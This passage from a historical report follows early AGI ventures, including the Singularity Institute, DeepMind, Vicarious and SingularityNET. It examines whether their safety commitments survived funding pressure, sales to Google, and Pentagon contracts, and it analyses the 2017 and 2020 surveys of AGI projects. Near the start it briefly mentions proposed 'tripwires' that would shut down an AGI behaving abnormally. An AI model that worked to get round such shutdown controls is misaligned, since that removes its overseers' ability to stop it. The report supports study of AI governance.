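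Karnofsky's point about accountability also has some merit. A customer soon notices when translation software doesn't work, but somebody who pays for a theory of Friendliness has to rely largely on the theorists to report their progress. Tallinn admitted that he knew little about the Institute's research output. Having met the staff, he vouched for their intelligence, and he thought their most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He would have liked more practical tools, such as "tripwires" that shut down an AGI if it behaves abnormally, much like the counter Yudkowsky had proposed in 2001. The Institute's funding allowed it to stop building and to go for years without a result that an outsider could easily check.

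Donations allowed the Institute to hold off building an AGI, and its donors' beliefs encouraged it to. The donors gave because they believed the argument that AGI was dangerous, and many would probably have left if the Institute had started to build one without the proof it had promised. A rich donor who wanted the Singularity as soon as possible would have pushed it to build.

Yudkowsky's position was similar. He lost standing among AGI builders by admitting that he was not ready, but his reputation with donors depended on the safety argument. Emerson advertised him as a leading expert on "moral AI". Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called the lead AGI developer at Google, as telling AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Goertzel could not have told Novamente's clients that he was unable to do the work and still expected them to pay him.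 When Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew how to build a safe AGI, he gave donors a reason to fund more of his research.

### How much the Institute gave up

Critics could reasonably say that the Institute had abandoned very little, since it had only a design on paper and a cancelled programming language. One hostile commenter on the 2008 essay ridiculed the idea that only great self-restraint kept Yudkowsky from writing code that would destroy the world, and said he had the luxury of a position "never put to the test". This was close to the truth in 2004, when the Institute had $9,000 and could hardly have built an AGI even if it had wanted to.

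This is less true of later years. Karnofsky published a long critique of the Institute in 2012, but he later co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, which had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That would have paid 24 people, about the number of staff Yudkowsky had imagined in 2000, $150,000 a year each for about four years. MIRI could have afforded the kind of AGI project its founders had planned, though perhaps not with these donors' consent, and it did not start one. The promise of 2004 therefore counts as kept, although the Institute gave up almost nothing by keeping it until it had money.

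A second criticism is that the Institute may have increased the danger by talking about it. In April 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* announced that the Institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. To make anyone worry about AGI, the Institute first had to convince them that AGI was possible and perhaps near, and an ambitious listener might decide to build it before somebody worse did. This effect is plausible but hard to measure. Amodei went on to lead a company that builds some of the most capable AI systems, but in 2011 he was sceptical of the Institute's whole framework, and nothing he said in that conversation suggests that it had recruited him to the cause.

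Shane Legg made a different objection in a comment on the 2008 essay. He thought anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness and AGI design could not be separated, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI".

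Legg's case depends on how unlikely the careful group is to finish first. Suppose a rival's AI has a 5% chance of being safe, while the Institute's would have a 10% chance if it hurried and a 90% chance if it were patient. If hurrying gives the Institute a 20% chance of being first, it adds one percentage point to the world's chance of a safe AGI (0.20 × 0.05). Patience adds more than that only if the patient Institute has at least a 1.2% chance of being first. The Institute had only a handful of staff, so its chance may have been lower.

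Another commenter suggested that if the Institute finished its theory of Friendliness while a rival was finishing an AGI, the two might be combined. But the rival would have to want the theory and be free to wait for it. Legg became such a rival two years later, when he co-founded DeepMind.

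## DeepMind and Vicarious: what a sale does to a safety commitment

DeepMind and Vicarious were both founded in 2010, about a decade after the first of these ventures. They belong in this report because their founders came from the same small circle and both companies became part of Alphabet. DeepMind's founders negotiated safety commitments with Google before the sale, whereas the sale of Voss's call-centre firm came with none.

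### Legg's route to DeepMind

Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and helped Voss with his 2002 paper, though it is unclear whether Voss employed him at Adaptive AI. Legg then wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in Switzerland and moved to University College London. There he met Demis Hassabis, a games designer who had retrained as a neuroscientist. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since their schooldays.

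Legg was unusually frank about the danger. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, he named AI as the greatest risk of the century. He put the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI arrived at perhaps 5%, perhaps 50%, and thought nobody had a good estimate. He had also told Yudkowsky that he expected powerful AGI to come before Friendliness. Someone who believes both things expects a dangerous machine whatever he does, and may reasonably prefer to help build it. But these were forecasts and did not commit DeepMind to anything.

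DeepMind made its first public appearance in August 2010 at the Singularity Institute's annual Summit. According to Hodson's 2019 profile, *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. It worked, and Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

The Institute had promised not to start a dangerous project itself, but it ran the event where a far more capable AGI company found 70% of its initial funding. This is better evidence than most for the complaint that the Institute's warnings encouraged people to build AGI. However, Hassabis already meant to build it and might have reached Thiel some other way.

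Thiel was unlikely to urge caution. He had told the previous year's Summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long. Jaan Tallinn, the Institute's donor, invested for nearly the opposite reason. He has said he contacted a couple of AI companies, including DeepMind, because he thought they should know the argument for AI safety. Being a shareholder gave him a reason to take part in the company's discussions, but only while he held the shares.

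### What Google is supposed to have agreed to

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put the price at more than $500 million. Hodson gives $600 million and says the early investors made a 5,000% return, which is a profit of about £70 million on Thiel's stake.

The founders were in a strong position because Facebook also wanted the company and DeepMind still had plenty of cash. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the conditions. Neither side has published the contract, so everything known about its terms comes from people who described them.

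| Reported term | Who described it | Kind of statement, if the report is right |
|---|---|---|
| Google will set up an ethics board so that nobody abuses the technology | Two people familiar with the deal, to Efrati in 2014 | Binding rule |
| The board will control DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever creates it | One unnamed person, to Hodson in 2019 | Binding rule |
| Google cannot take over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally | Hodson, without a named source | Binding rule |
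| The military will not get DeepMind's technology | Hassabis, in a 2015 interview | Binding rule if the contract includes it, otherwise a conduct promise |

The agreement in the second row would be the strongest safety commitment in this history if it was as described. Hodson's source called it the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement and said senior barristers in London had drawn it up. By this account, it gave DeepMind solid legal grounds for keeping control of its most dangerous technology. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

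Such a document probably existed, given the name and the barristers. The claim that it was strong is less certain, because it comes from one person, and people close to a deal often think well of its terms. A lawyer would want to know how the agreement defined AGI, who decided that it had arrived, and what happened if Google disagreed.

Hassabis said in 2015 that the founders had agreed to the sale on the condition that Google not use their technology for military or intelligence purposes. The scope of that condition depends on its exact wording, because "DeepMind's technology" could mean the programs that existed in 2014 or everything the company's staff would ever build.

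### The ethics board

For two years outsiders could only guess what the board was for. *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (Lin and Selinger, 2014) asked whether it was a basic precaution or a last desperate attempt to save humanity from extinction. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google about the board's members and meetings. It got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well", and that it was internal and discussed confidential matters.

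The board, or something like it, had by then met at least once, and it had gone badly. The *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, describes a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Suleyman had pushed hardest for such a board. Hassabis hoped to bring the best AI developers into a single team, rather like the Manhattan Project, so that they would not race each other. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended the meeting. In Mallaby's telling, they used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans to help start a rival, OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed. OpenAI launched in December 2015, the month before Hassabis gave his reassuring answer to The Guardian.

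People who understand AGI well enough to oversee a company could often compete with it. Yudkowsky foresaw a version of this problem in 2001, so he proposed an adviser who would take no part in building an AGI. DeepMind might have avoided the problem by choosing academics or retired judges as overseers, but they would have found it harder to tell when the company was wrong.

An internal board avoids leaks, but its members work for the people they are supposed to restrain. One source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. Suleyman left his job at DeepMind in 2019, and by 2021 there were reports of an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. That may have been a different board. If it was the same one, Google's executives had become the majority on a board meant to check their own company.

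Google honoured the agreement to the extent that it set up a board. But no decision by the board is publicly known to have required Google to give anything up, so there is no basis for counting the commitment as kept. The clause about AGI is untested because DeepMind has not announced that it has built AGI.

### A smaller promise, tested sooner

DeepMind's work with patient records tested its independence much earlier than AGI could. In February 2016 the company set up a health division under Suleyman. The division's app, Streams, needed confidential data to warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition worsened. Suleyman wrote that the data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

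He also appointed nine independent reviewers. Their chair, Julian Huppert, explained in the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that the panel would act as a watchdog, advise the company and draw public attention to its failings. It could not give orders. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show. People who spoke to Hodson said Bracken had asked for the powers of a company director and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident. Huppert considered the members' freedom to speak publicly more radical than what Bracken wanted.

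In November 2018 Google announced that a new division, Google Health, would absorb DeepMind's health division. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that Streams "becoming a Google service" did not allow Google to use the data for its other products.

The new assurance gave patients real protection against much of what they had feared. But it was narrower than Suleyman's original promise, which had ruled out any association with a Google service, and Streams was about to become one. The promise therefore counts as revised. It had lasted less than three years, and Suleyman was still at the company when it changed. The reviewers could complain about the change but had no vote on it.

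### The failed attempt at independence

DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks the month before. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists two of the options, a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on.

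It is odd that the founders needed to ask for a new legal form, which would have added little if the 2014 agreement already put AGI beyond Google's control. Perhaps the agreement covered only a finished AGI and left Google free to direct everything that came before it, or perhaps the founders had come to doubt that they could enforce it. Either would mean the agreement was weaker than Hodson's source believed.

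Google's refusal is easier to understand in light of DeepMind's losses. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Google had paid roughly £360 million for the company, at the exchange rate of early 2014, so that one year's loss was more than three quarters of the purchase price. An owner that has covered such losses has little reason to give up control as the technology becomes valuable. Google is not known to have promised the form of independence the founders wanted.

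Google instead merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, in 2023. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to chair the unit and become Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, answers directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In a second article by Nolan, *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, several engineers said they feared the firewall between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

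In his note to staff about the change, Hassabis wrote that he believed AGI was close. If he is right, the main clause of the 2014 agreement will soon matter for the first time, but nobody outside the company knows whether it is still in force.

### Weapons

Google adopted its own limit on military work in 2018, after employees protested a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Its new AI principles ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind's three founders also signed a public pledge that year not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

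In February 2025 Google removed the section on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued in a post about the new version that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security. Google published the new text, so the commitment counts as revised. Google didn't need any outsider's consent, because the principles were its own policy.

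The condition that Hassabis had described in 2015 came under pressure in 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it put their models to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes his campaign to make Google refuse too. Then a research scientist at the company, he collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight methods, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but it went no further.

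Google signed the deal in late April 2026. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. Turner, who resigned, says the deal contains no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by AI, and that its terms are weaker than even OpenAI's. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, left in October over the company's military contracts. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not go on working for a company that was going to help kill people.

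Turner opposed the deal and warns that readers cannot verify his accounts of private conversations, but nobody disputes that Google signed it. According to a section heading in Turner's essay, Hassabis insisted afterwards that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That would be true of the 2025 version, which no longer mentioned weapons, but not of the 2018 version.

It is harder to tell whether Google also broke a condition of the sale. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* assumes that it did, and calls the episode "a cautionary tale". If the condition covered the models that DeepMind's staff now build, Google dropped it without saying so. If it covered only the technology of 2014, or was an informal understanding never written into the contract, Google may not have broken it. Hassabis presumably knows what the condition was, and he is not known to have accused Google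 of breaking it.

### Vicarious and its flexible purpose

Vicarious tried to protect its aims through its legal form. D. Scott Phoenix, who founded the company with Dileep George of Numenta, said in Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence* that human-level AI could help to cure cancer or invent fusion power "in hours or days". A machine that fast would also be dangerous if its goals were wrong.

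He had far less trouble raising money than Goertzel or Voss. Knowledge at Wharton reported that his backers included Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, and a directory entry, *Scott Phoenix*, puts the total raised at about $250 million. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. In January 2015, the founders of both Vicarious and DeepMind signed an open letter that called for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial but did not oblige them to do any.

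The company's patents list it as Vicarious FPC, short for flexible purpose corporation. California created this form in 2012, so Vicarious must have adopted it after its founding. An ordinary corporation's directors risk a lawsuit if they sacrifice too much profit for the public good. A flexible purpose corporation writes a "special purpose" into its charter, such as a benefit to society or the environment, and its directors may pursue that purpose at some cost to profit. They must also report their progress to shareholders.

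Under this form, directors have wide discretion over how much weight to give the special purpose, and only shareholders can sue them over it. The main protection is that owners of two thirds of each class of shares must approve any change to the purpose, or any merger that would end it. Anyone with more than a third of one class can therefore block either.

A search found no text of Vicarious's special purpose, so the purpose may not have mentioned safety. If it did, the safety commitment was binding, and investors could enforce it, but the public could not.

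Vicarious aimed its early work at robots. By 2015, Phoenix and George were describing robots that would do people's cleaning (Mangalindan, 2015, *In development*). In 2022 Intrinsic, an Alphabet company that makes software for industrial robots, bought the business, and George went to DeepMind. As the only shareholder, Alphabet could now vote to keep the special purpose, change it or dissolve the company. Musk could no longer monitor the research as an investor. The founders' hopes for human-level AI are untested, and nothing suggests that Alphabet adopted the special purpose.

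### How control passes to the buyer

Shareholders may sell a careful company even if all of them want it to stay careful. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift". Suppose a company has 1,000 small shareholders. A buyer offers each of them £10 more than their shares are otherwise worth, and plans to scrap a safety rule that each would pay £50 to keep. If one shareholder's refusal has a 1% chance of stopping the sale, refusing means giving up £10 for a benefit worth 50p on average. So they all sell, and each ends up £40 worse off by their own reckoning. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* starts from this theory and concludes that even the special structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well equipped to ensure safety.

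DeepMind's founders and main investors can't use this excuse, because there were so few of them that one refusal would have mattered. They relied instead on the conditions they had negotiated.

The sale left those conditions vulnerable because Google now holds all of DeepMind's votes. Under British law, 75% of the votes is enough to rewrite a company's articles, the document that sets out how it governs itself. A safety rule in DeepMind's articles would last only as long as Google wanted it to, unless someone else held a special share with a veto.

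A contract is harder to change because both parties have to agree. But when a company signs a contract with its future owner, the owner soon controls both parties. Google could make DeepMind accept an amendment or tell it not to sue. According to Hodson, the Review Agreement gave legal backing to DeepMind, the company Google bought. The founders could have avoided this problem by giving the right to sue to someone Google did not own, such as a charity or themselves as individuals, which English law has allowed since 1999. They may have done so, but no report mentions it.

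Even a founder with the right to sue would have trouble getting a useful remedy. Courts normally award money for a loss, and a founder loses no money if Google sells AI to an army, so he would have to persuade a judge to order Google to stop.

He would also need to find out about the breach. Most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously, and some cited strict non-disclosure agreements. Researchers complained about having to get through layers of internal approval before submitting a paper. DeepMind said it had to be careful not to frighten the public about AGI. A startup can be just as secretive, but a sale moves the final decision about what to publish from the founders to the owner.

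That left the staff's power to resign, which may have protected DeepMind more than any document did. Google preferred letting its researchers work somewhat apart from the rest of the company to losing them to Facebook or Apple. But the founders had a financial reason to stay. Hodson estimated Hassabis's stock at around £100 million, and a source said that Alphabet had put off the founders' final payments by two years. The threat of resignation also weakens as the buyer hires more people who never knew the old company. Turner guessed in 2026 that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit but might listen if ten hard-to-replace ones were ready to go, and he did not find ten who were.

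### What the buyer's money paid for

The best argument for the sale is that independent ventures like those of Voss and Goertzel could hardly afford to work on safety. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017, and 1% of that would equal all the money it raised at the start. Google also let it do research for years without a profitable product, whereas Hassabis had once planned to fund the company by making games.

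Google's money also speeds up AGI, which leaves less time for safety work. Suppose an independent DeepMind would have spent £200,000 a year on safety and reached AGI in 30 years, while with Google's money it spends £2 million a year and gets there in 12. Total spending on safety before AGI rises from £6 million to £24 million. On these invented figures, the sale looks good if safety depends mainly on money, but bad if it depends on slow experiments and public debate, which more money can't speed up much.

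Google's resources also made a more specific promise possible. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024 and revised since, lists "Critical Capability Levels", levels of ability in areas such as cyberattack at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. The company says it will test for these levels and plan its response before models reach them. Yudkowsky's 2001 rules also used capabilities as triggers, but no startup of that time had the staff to run such tests.

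The Framework is public and detailed, so outsiders can notice if Google falls short of it. But it is still a conduct promise. Google wrote it and can change it, as it changed its AI principles, and nobody else has a known right to enforce it.

*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* reports that in 2026 Hassabis asked for a standards body within the US government to oversee the leading AI laboratories, modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The body would be similar to the agency that Hibbard proposed in 2003, and unlike an internal ethics board, it could give Google orders. But it would be part of the US government, which had just signed Google up for classified military work.

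## How many AGI projects said anything about safety: the surveys of 2017 and 2020

Some of the ventures described so far published nothing about how they would keep an AGI safe, or only their founder's hopes. Before 2017, nobody had counted how many other AGI projects published anything more, so it was hard to tell whether this was unusual. That year Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), tried to find every active AGI project in the world. His reason, which he gave in a letter printed in de Neufville's *November Newsletter*, was that plenty of research on AGI risk already existed, some of it by GCRI, but it had little connection with what AGI developers were doing.

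Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, identified 45 projects. He repeated the survey in 2020 with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, and they found 72 projects in 37 countries. They could not identify any position on safety for 38 of the 72. They did most of their work between June and September 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so the figures are a poor guide to today's AI companies.

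### How they searched and classified

According to GCRI's summary of the 2017 survey, Baum went through 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches on Google. In 2020 the team added Crunchbase, a directory of companies, GitHub, where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers of the first survey. A project counted as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years.

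Fitzgerald and colleagues then sorted the projects by seven attributes, including goals and engagement with safety. For goals, they accepted only explicit statements by the project's own people. By that standard, 38 of the 72 projects aimed to benefit humanity, 26 aimed to advance knowledge and 18 had no clear goal. Some had more than one goal. Only three listed making money as a goal, although 45 belonged at least partly to for-profit companies, which is a good reason not to take the humanitarian figure too literally.

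For safety there were four categories:

- **Active:** the project has dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- **Moderate:** it acknowledges the issue but has no dedicated efforts.
- **Dismissive:** it argues that the concerns are wrong or misguided.
- **Unspecified:** the public sources do not support a judgement.

Most projects classed as "unspecified" said nothing about safety, but the Russian company Mind Simulation was classed that way even though it listed "friendliness" among its main principles. A project that fitted two categories was given the more favourable one, so a project whose founder did some safety work and ridiculed everybody else's fears would count as "active".

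### Almost all of the growth came from better searching

The count rose from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020 mostly because the 2020 team found projects that Baum had missed. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list, 24 had already been active in 2017, though six of these could not have been found then because they had no public presence. The team also found one project that had been active in 2017 but had since stopped. Adding these 25 to Baum's 45 gives 70 projects for 2017. On this count, 15 projects started over the three years and 13 stopped, so the field grew by two.

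Fitzgerald and colleagues recalculated the 2017 figures under their own rules, which allows a fair comparison.

| Engagement with safety | 2017, Baum's 45 projects | 2017, all 70 later identified | 2020, 72 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |

The share of projects active on safety rose slightly between 2017 and 2020, from 23% of 70 projects to 25% of 72. Comparing the first column with the last suggests a fall, from 29% to 25%, but the first column leaves out 25 projects that Baum missed. Those projects were mostly small and only three were active on safety, so including them lowers the 2017 share. Fitzgerald and colleagues likewise found that, for their other trends, the real changes since 2017 were small compared with the differences between the two surveys.

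### Were companies more careful than universities?

Baum reported in 2017 that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. The 2020 survey team still thought academic projects had done relatively little on safety. They gave only a partial breakdown by institution, but the rest can be worked out by adding up their project entries.

| Where the project was based | Projects | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified |
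|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 42 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 19 |
| Universities only | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Nonprofits only | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Government only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No institution | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Two types at once | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Counting both active projects, which had dedicated safety efforts, and moderate ones, which only acknowledged the problem, 45% of company projects were engaged with safety, against 38% of university projects. One more engaged university project would have reversed the order. Universities led on active projects alone, 31% to 21%. All four dismissive projects belonged to private companies.

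The universities' lead is also fragile, because it would nearly disappear if one doubtful case, Leabra, were reclassified. Leabra is a brain-modelling project at the University of California, Davis. Its entry classes it as active because of a 2017 paper with "some initial ideas" for making brain-like AGI safer. Elsewhere, Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that Leabra should be coded as moderate, which would lower the universities' active share to 23%.

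The evidence for an "active" rating also varies widely. For eight of the 18 active projects, the entries cite safety research, a safety team or a joint research programme. For the other ten, they cite only statements, usually on the project's website. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, was rated active for describing its AI as "Trustworthy AI - Explainable - Reliable – Repeatable". Charles Simon, who built the program Brain Simulator II, had written a book with a whole chapter on the threats from AGI, but his project was rated only moderate. Five of the eight projects with stronger evidence were based at universities, and the other three were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Czech company GoodAI. The entries don't cite everything the team found, so some of the ten may have done more than their entries show.

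### The entries for the older ventures

Six of the 72 projects belonged to the ventures in this history or to their successors. Their codes match the record unevenly.

Both surveys classified **OpenCog** as active on safety (Baum listed it as CogPrime). The 2020 entry relies on the project's belief that an AGI could reach "a much higher level of commonsensically ethical behavior" than any human being, which is only a forecast. Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals of 2012 would have been better evidence, and they make the classification defensible.

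The 2020 survey rated SingularityNET "unspecified" on safety, which looks like a mistake, since the goal of benevolence in its 2019 white paper should have earned a "moderate". OpenCog was rated at the opposite end of the scale, even though Goertzel led both projects, SingularityNET used OpenCog's technology, and he commented on a draft of the survey. Judging by the complaints of SingularityNET's Supervisory Council in 2024, however, "unspecified" may have been closer to what the project was doing in practice.

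Voss's company appears as AGi3, short for AGI Innovations, with Aigo as its product. Voss, who had helped to name the field, founded it in 2013, but it was missing from Baum's list, the first survey of AGI projects. The 2020 team rated it moderate on safety because Voss said in a 2015 interview that AGI involved "risks and dangers". He also believed that more intelligence would make AI safer, which the rating doesn't reflect. AGi3 was one of the three projects that listed profit as a goal.

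Both surveys classed Numenta as dismissive of safety, and in this case the label fits well. Hawkins had written in 2015, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity."

Vicarious moved from moderate to active. Its website promised to "maintain high standards of industrial safety" and to deal with safety issues as it developed products. These are promises about conduct, but they read like promises to prevent injuries from factory robots, and they fall short of a dedicated effort on AGI safety. According to the entry, Vicarious reportedly chose its legal form so that it could pursue social benefit instead of maximum profit, which is a clue to its unpublished special purpose.

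DeepMind was rated active on safety in both surveys and had the best claim of the six to that rating, because it was doing long-term safety research with OpenAI. But its entry omits the ethics board and the reported agreement with Google, which mattered more than the research to who would control an AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted Google's defence contracts and judged that they appeared unrelated to DeepMind. That judgement was reasonable in 2020 but would be much harder to defend after the Pentagon deal of 2026.

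The team listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in an appendix, not among the 72 projects, because it worked on safety and was not developing an AGI. This is consistent, but it means that a project that gives up building AGI because it can't do so safely drops out of the count, which lowers the share of projects active on safety.

### What the counts leave out

Both surveys relied on public documents, which could make the field look more or less negligent than it was. A company may work on safety without publishing anything about it. Fitzgerald and colleagues also warned that a reckless project might present "a responsible, ethical front to the public". They thought interviews with developers would help settle this. They searched only in English. Because six projects that existed in 2017 had not been visible at the time, they guessed that about six more were not visible in 2020.

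Each project also counts once, whatever its size. The largest had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest, and 30 of the 72 had roughly five people or fewer. Among the four largest, DeepMind and OpenAI were active on safety, while the two European brain-simulation projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were classed as unspecified. The finding that a quarter of projects were active on safety is therefore a poor guide to how much of the field's effort took place in such projects.

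A survey of active projects can't be used to track a promise over time, either. Webmind had closed long before Baum began surveying projects. AIDEUS, a Russian project that had published research on AGI safety, was active in 2017 and gone by 2020, but its absence from the list doesn't show whether anyone kept to its ideas. The 2020 list still included Uber's AI laboratory, which Uber had just shut down.

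The largest group that Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded was projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and did not explicitly say they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to examine one by one, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI at all. Even Google Brain, which later merged with DeepMind, was excluded as insufficiently focused on AGI. They acknowledged that if deep learning could lead to AGI, the field would look substantially different from the one they had described.

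## What went with survival: comparing the cases and testing the explanations

Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded what AGI projects said about safety in a single year. Learning why some commitments last requires following the same ventures through a bankruptcy, a sale or a change of funders. The table compares eight ventures. It lists SingularityNET separately from Novamente because Goertzel financed the two differently and made different promises for each.

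| Venture | Main safety statement | Kind | Source of money | Pressure it met | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind | Its programs could be compassionate | Forecast and weak design claim | Angel and venture investors | Bankruptcy | Untested |
| Novamente | Friendliness, later joy, growth and choice, as built-in goals | Design claim | Software contracts | Little time for AGI, and a founder who changed his mind | Revised |
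| SingularityNET | Token holders would gradually take control | Conduct promise | Token sale | A merger, and a Foundation that ran everything | Voting power untested; wallets still not handed over in 2024 |
| Adaptive AI | A rational machine would be moral | Forecast | Private investment | Need for customers | Untested |
| Numenta | A machine without built-in desires would be harmless | Forecast | Founders and private investors | Change of product | Untested |
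| Singularity Institute | No dangerous project without proof of a good outcome | Conduct promise | Donations | Fear that rivals would build AGI first | Kept |
| DeepMind | An ethics board to control AGI, no military use, patient data apart from Google | Reported binding rules and a conduct promise | Venture capital, then Google | Sale, heavy losses, a Pentagon contract | AGI clause untested, data promise revised, military condition unclear |
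| Vicarious | A special purpose in its charter, text unknown | Possibly a binding rule | Venture capital and wealthy individuals | Sale to Alphabet | Unknown |

Only the Singularity Institute clearly kept a commitment to its own disadvantage. Commitments were no more durable in companies that survived longer. Numenta is still independent, but it never promised anything. As DeepMind grew from a £2 million startup into one of the world's leading AI laboratories, its promise about patient data became narrower and its ban on military use became doubtful.

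### Six possible explanations

Precise promises seem to have failed no less often than vague ones, even though their failures were easier to notice. The Institute's 2004 policy was fairly precise, since it named something the Institute would not do and the proof it would need first. Suleyman's promise about patient data was even more precise, but it lasted less than three years. SingularityNET's white paper gave years and voting majorities for the transfer of power, yet five years later the Foundation still held the keys to the community's wallets. Goertzel's hope that Webminds would be compassionate was too vague for anything to contradict.

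It is hard to tell whether legal enforcement helped. DeepMind and Vicarious had the strongest legal terms, and a single buyer ended up with all the votes in each. The Institute kept its promise not to start a project without proof, although probably nobody could have sued it for breaking that promise. These outcomes are only tentative evidence against enforcement, because DeepMind's agreement with Google is secret and the text of Vicarious's special purpose has not turned up. If DeepMind's lawyers have ever used the agreement to stop Google from doing something, outsiders would probably not have heard.

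Whether the founders kept control explains a little more. Yudkowsky helped to lead the Institute throughout, whereas the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious gave the final say to Alphabet. But a founder who stays in charge can also change his mind. Goertzel controlled Novamente from the start and still replaced its safety goals twice in two years. The SingularityNET Foundation kept control even though it had promised to give it away.

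The size of the sacrifice needed to keep a promise is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. The Institute gave up almost nothing until donors had made it fairly rich, and by then it had spent years explaining why nobody was ready to build an AGI. Keeping Suleyman's promise would have meant leaving Streams out of Google Health, and a firm ban on military use would have meant turning down the Pentagon. But the fit is partly a result of how we define a kept promise. We count a commitment as kept only if whoever made it gave something up, so the promises that required the least sacrifice are classed as untested and left out of the comparison. The size of the sacrifice also depends on what an organisation wants at the time. Giving up an AGI project would have been a great sacrifice for the Institute in 2000, but not once it had come to want a worldwide halt.

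How much the founders feared AGI explains which of them made promises better than it explains which of them kept them. Voss and Hawkins saw little danger, and neither is known to have made any safety commitment for his company. Yudkowsky and Legg both thought AGI might well kill everyone, but Yudkowsky put off building it while Legg co-founded DeepMind.

Critics seem to have influenced what founders wrote more than what companies did. Goertzel described Novamente's goal system partly because Yudkowsky had asked him to, and Google adopted its limits on military work after employees protested. But SL4's readers are not known to have obtained a firm promise from Webmind, Novamente or Adaptive AI, and in 2026 a petition with about 250 signatures did not stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. The Institute was unusual because many of the people most worried about AGI also funded it.

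### How little eight cases can prove

With six explanations and only eight cases, it is easy to find a meaningless pattern. Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, so eight ventures can cover at most an eighth of the possibilities. To isolate the effect of one factor, one would want to compare two ventures that differ only in that factor, but hardly any pairs here do.

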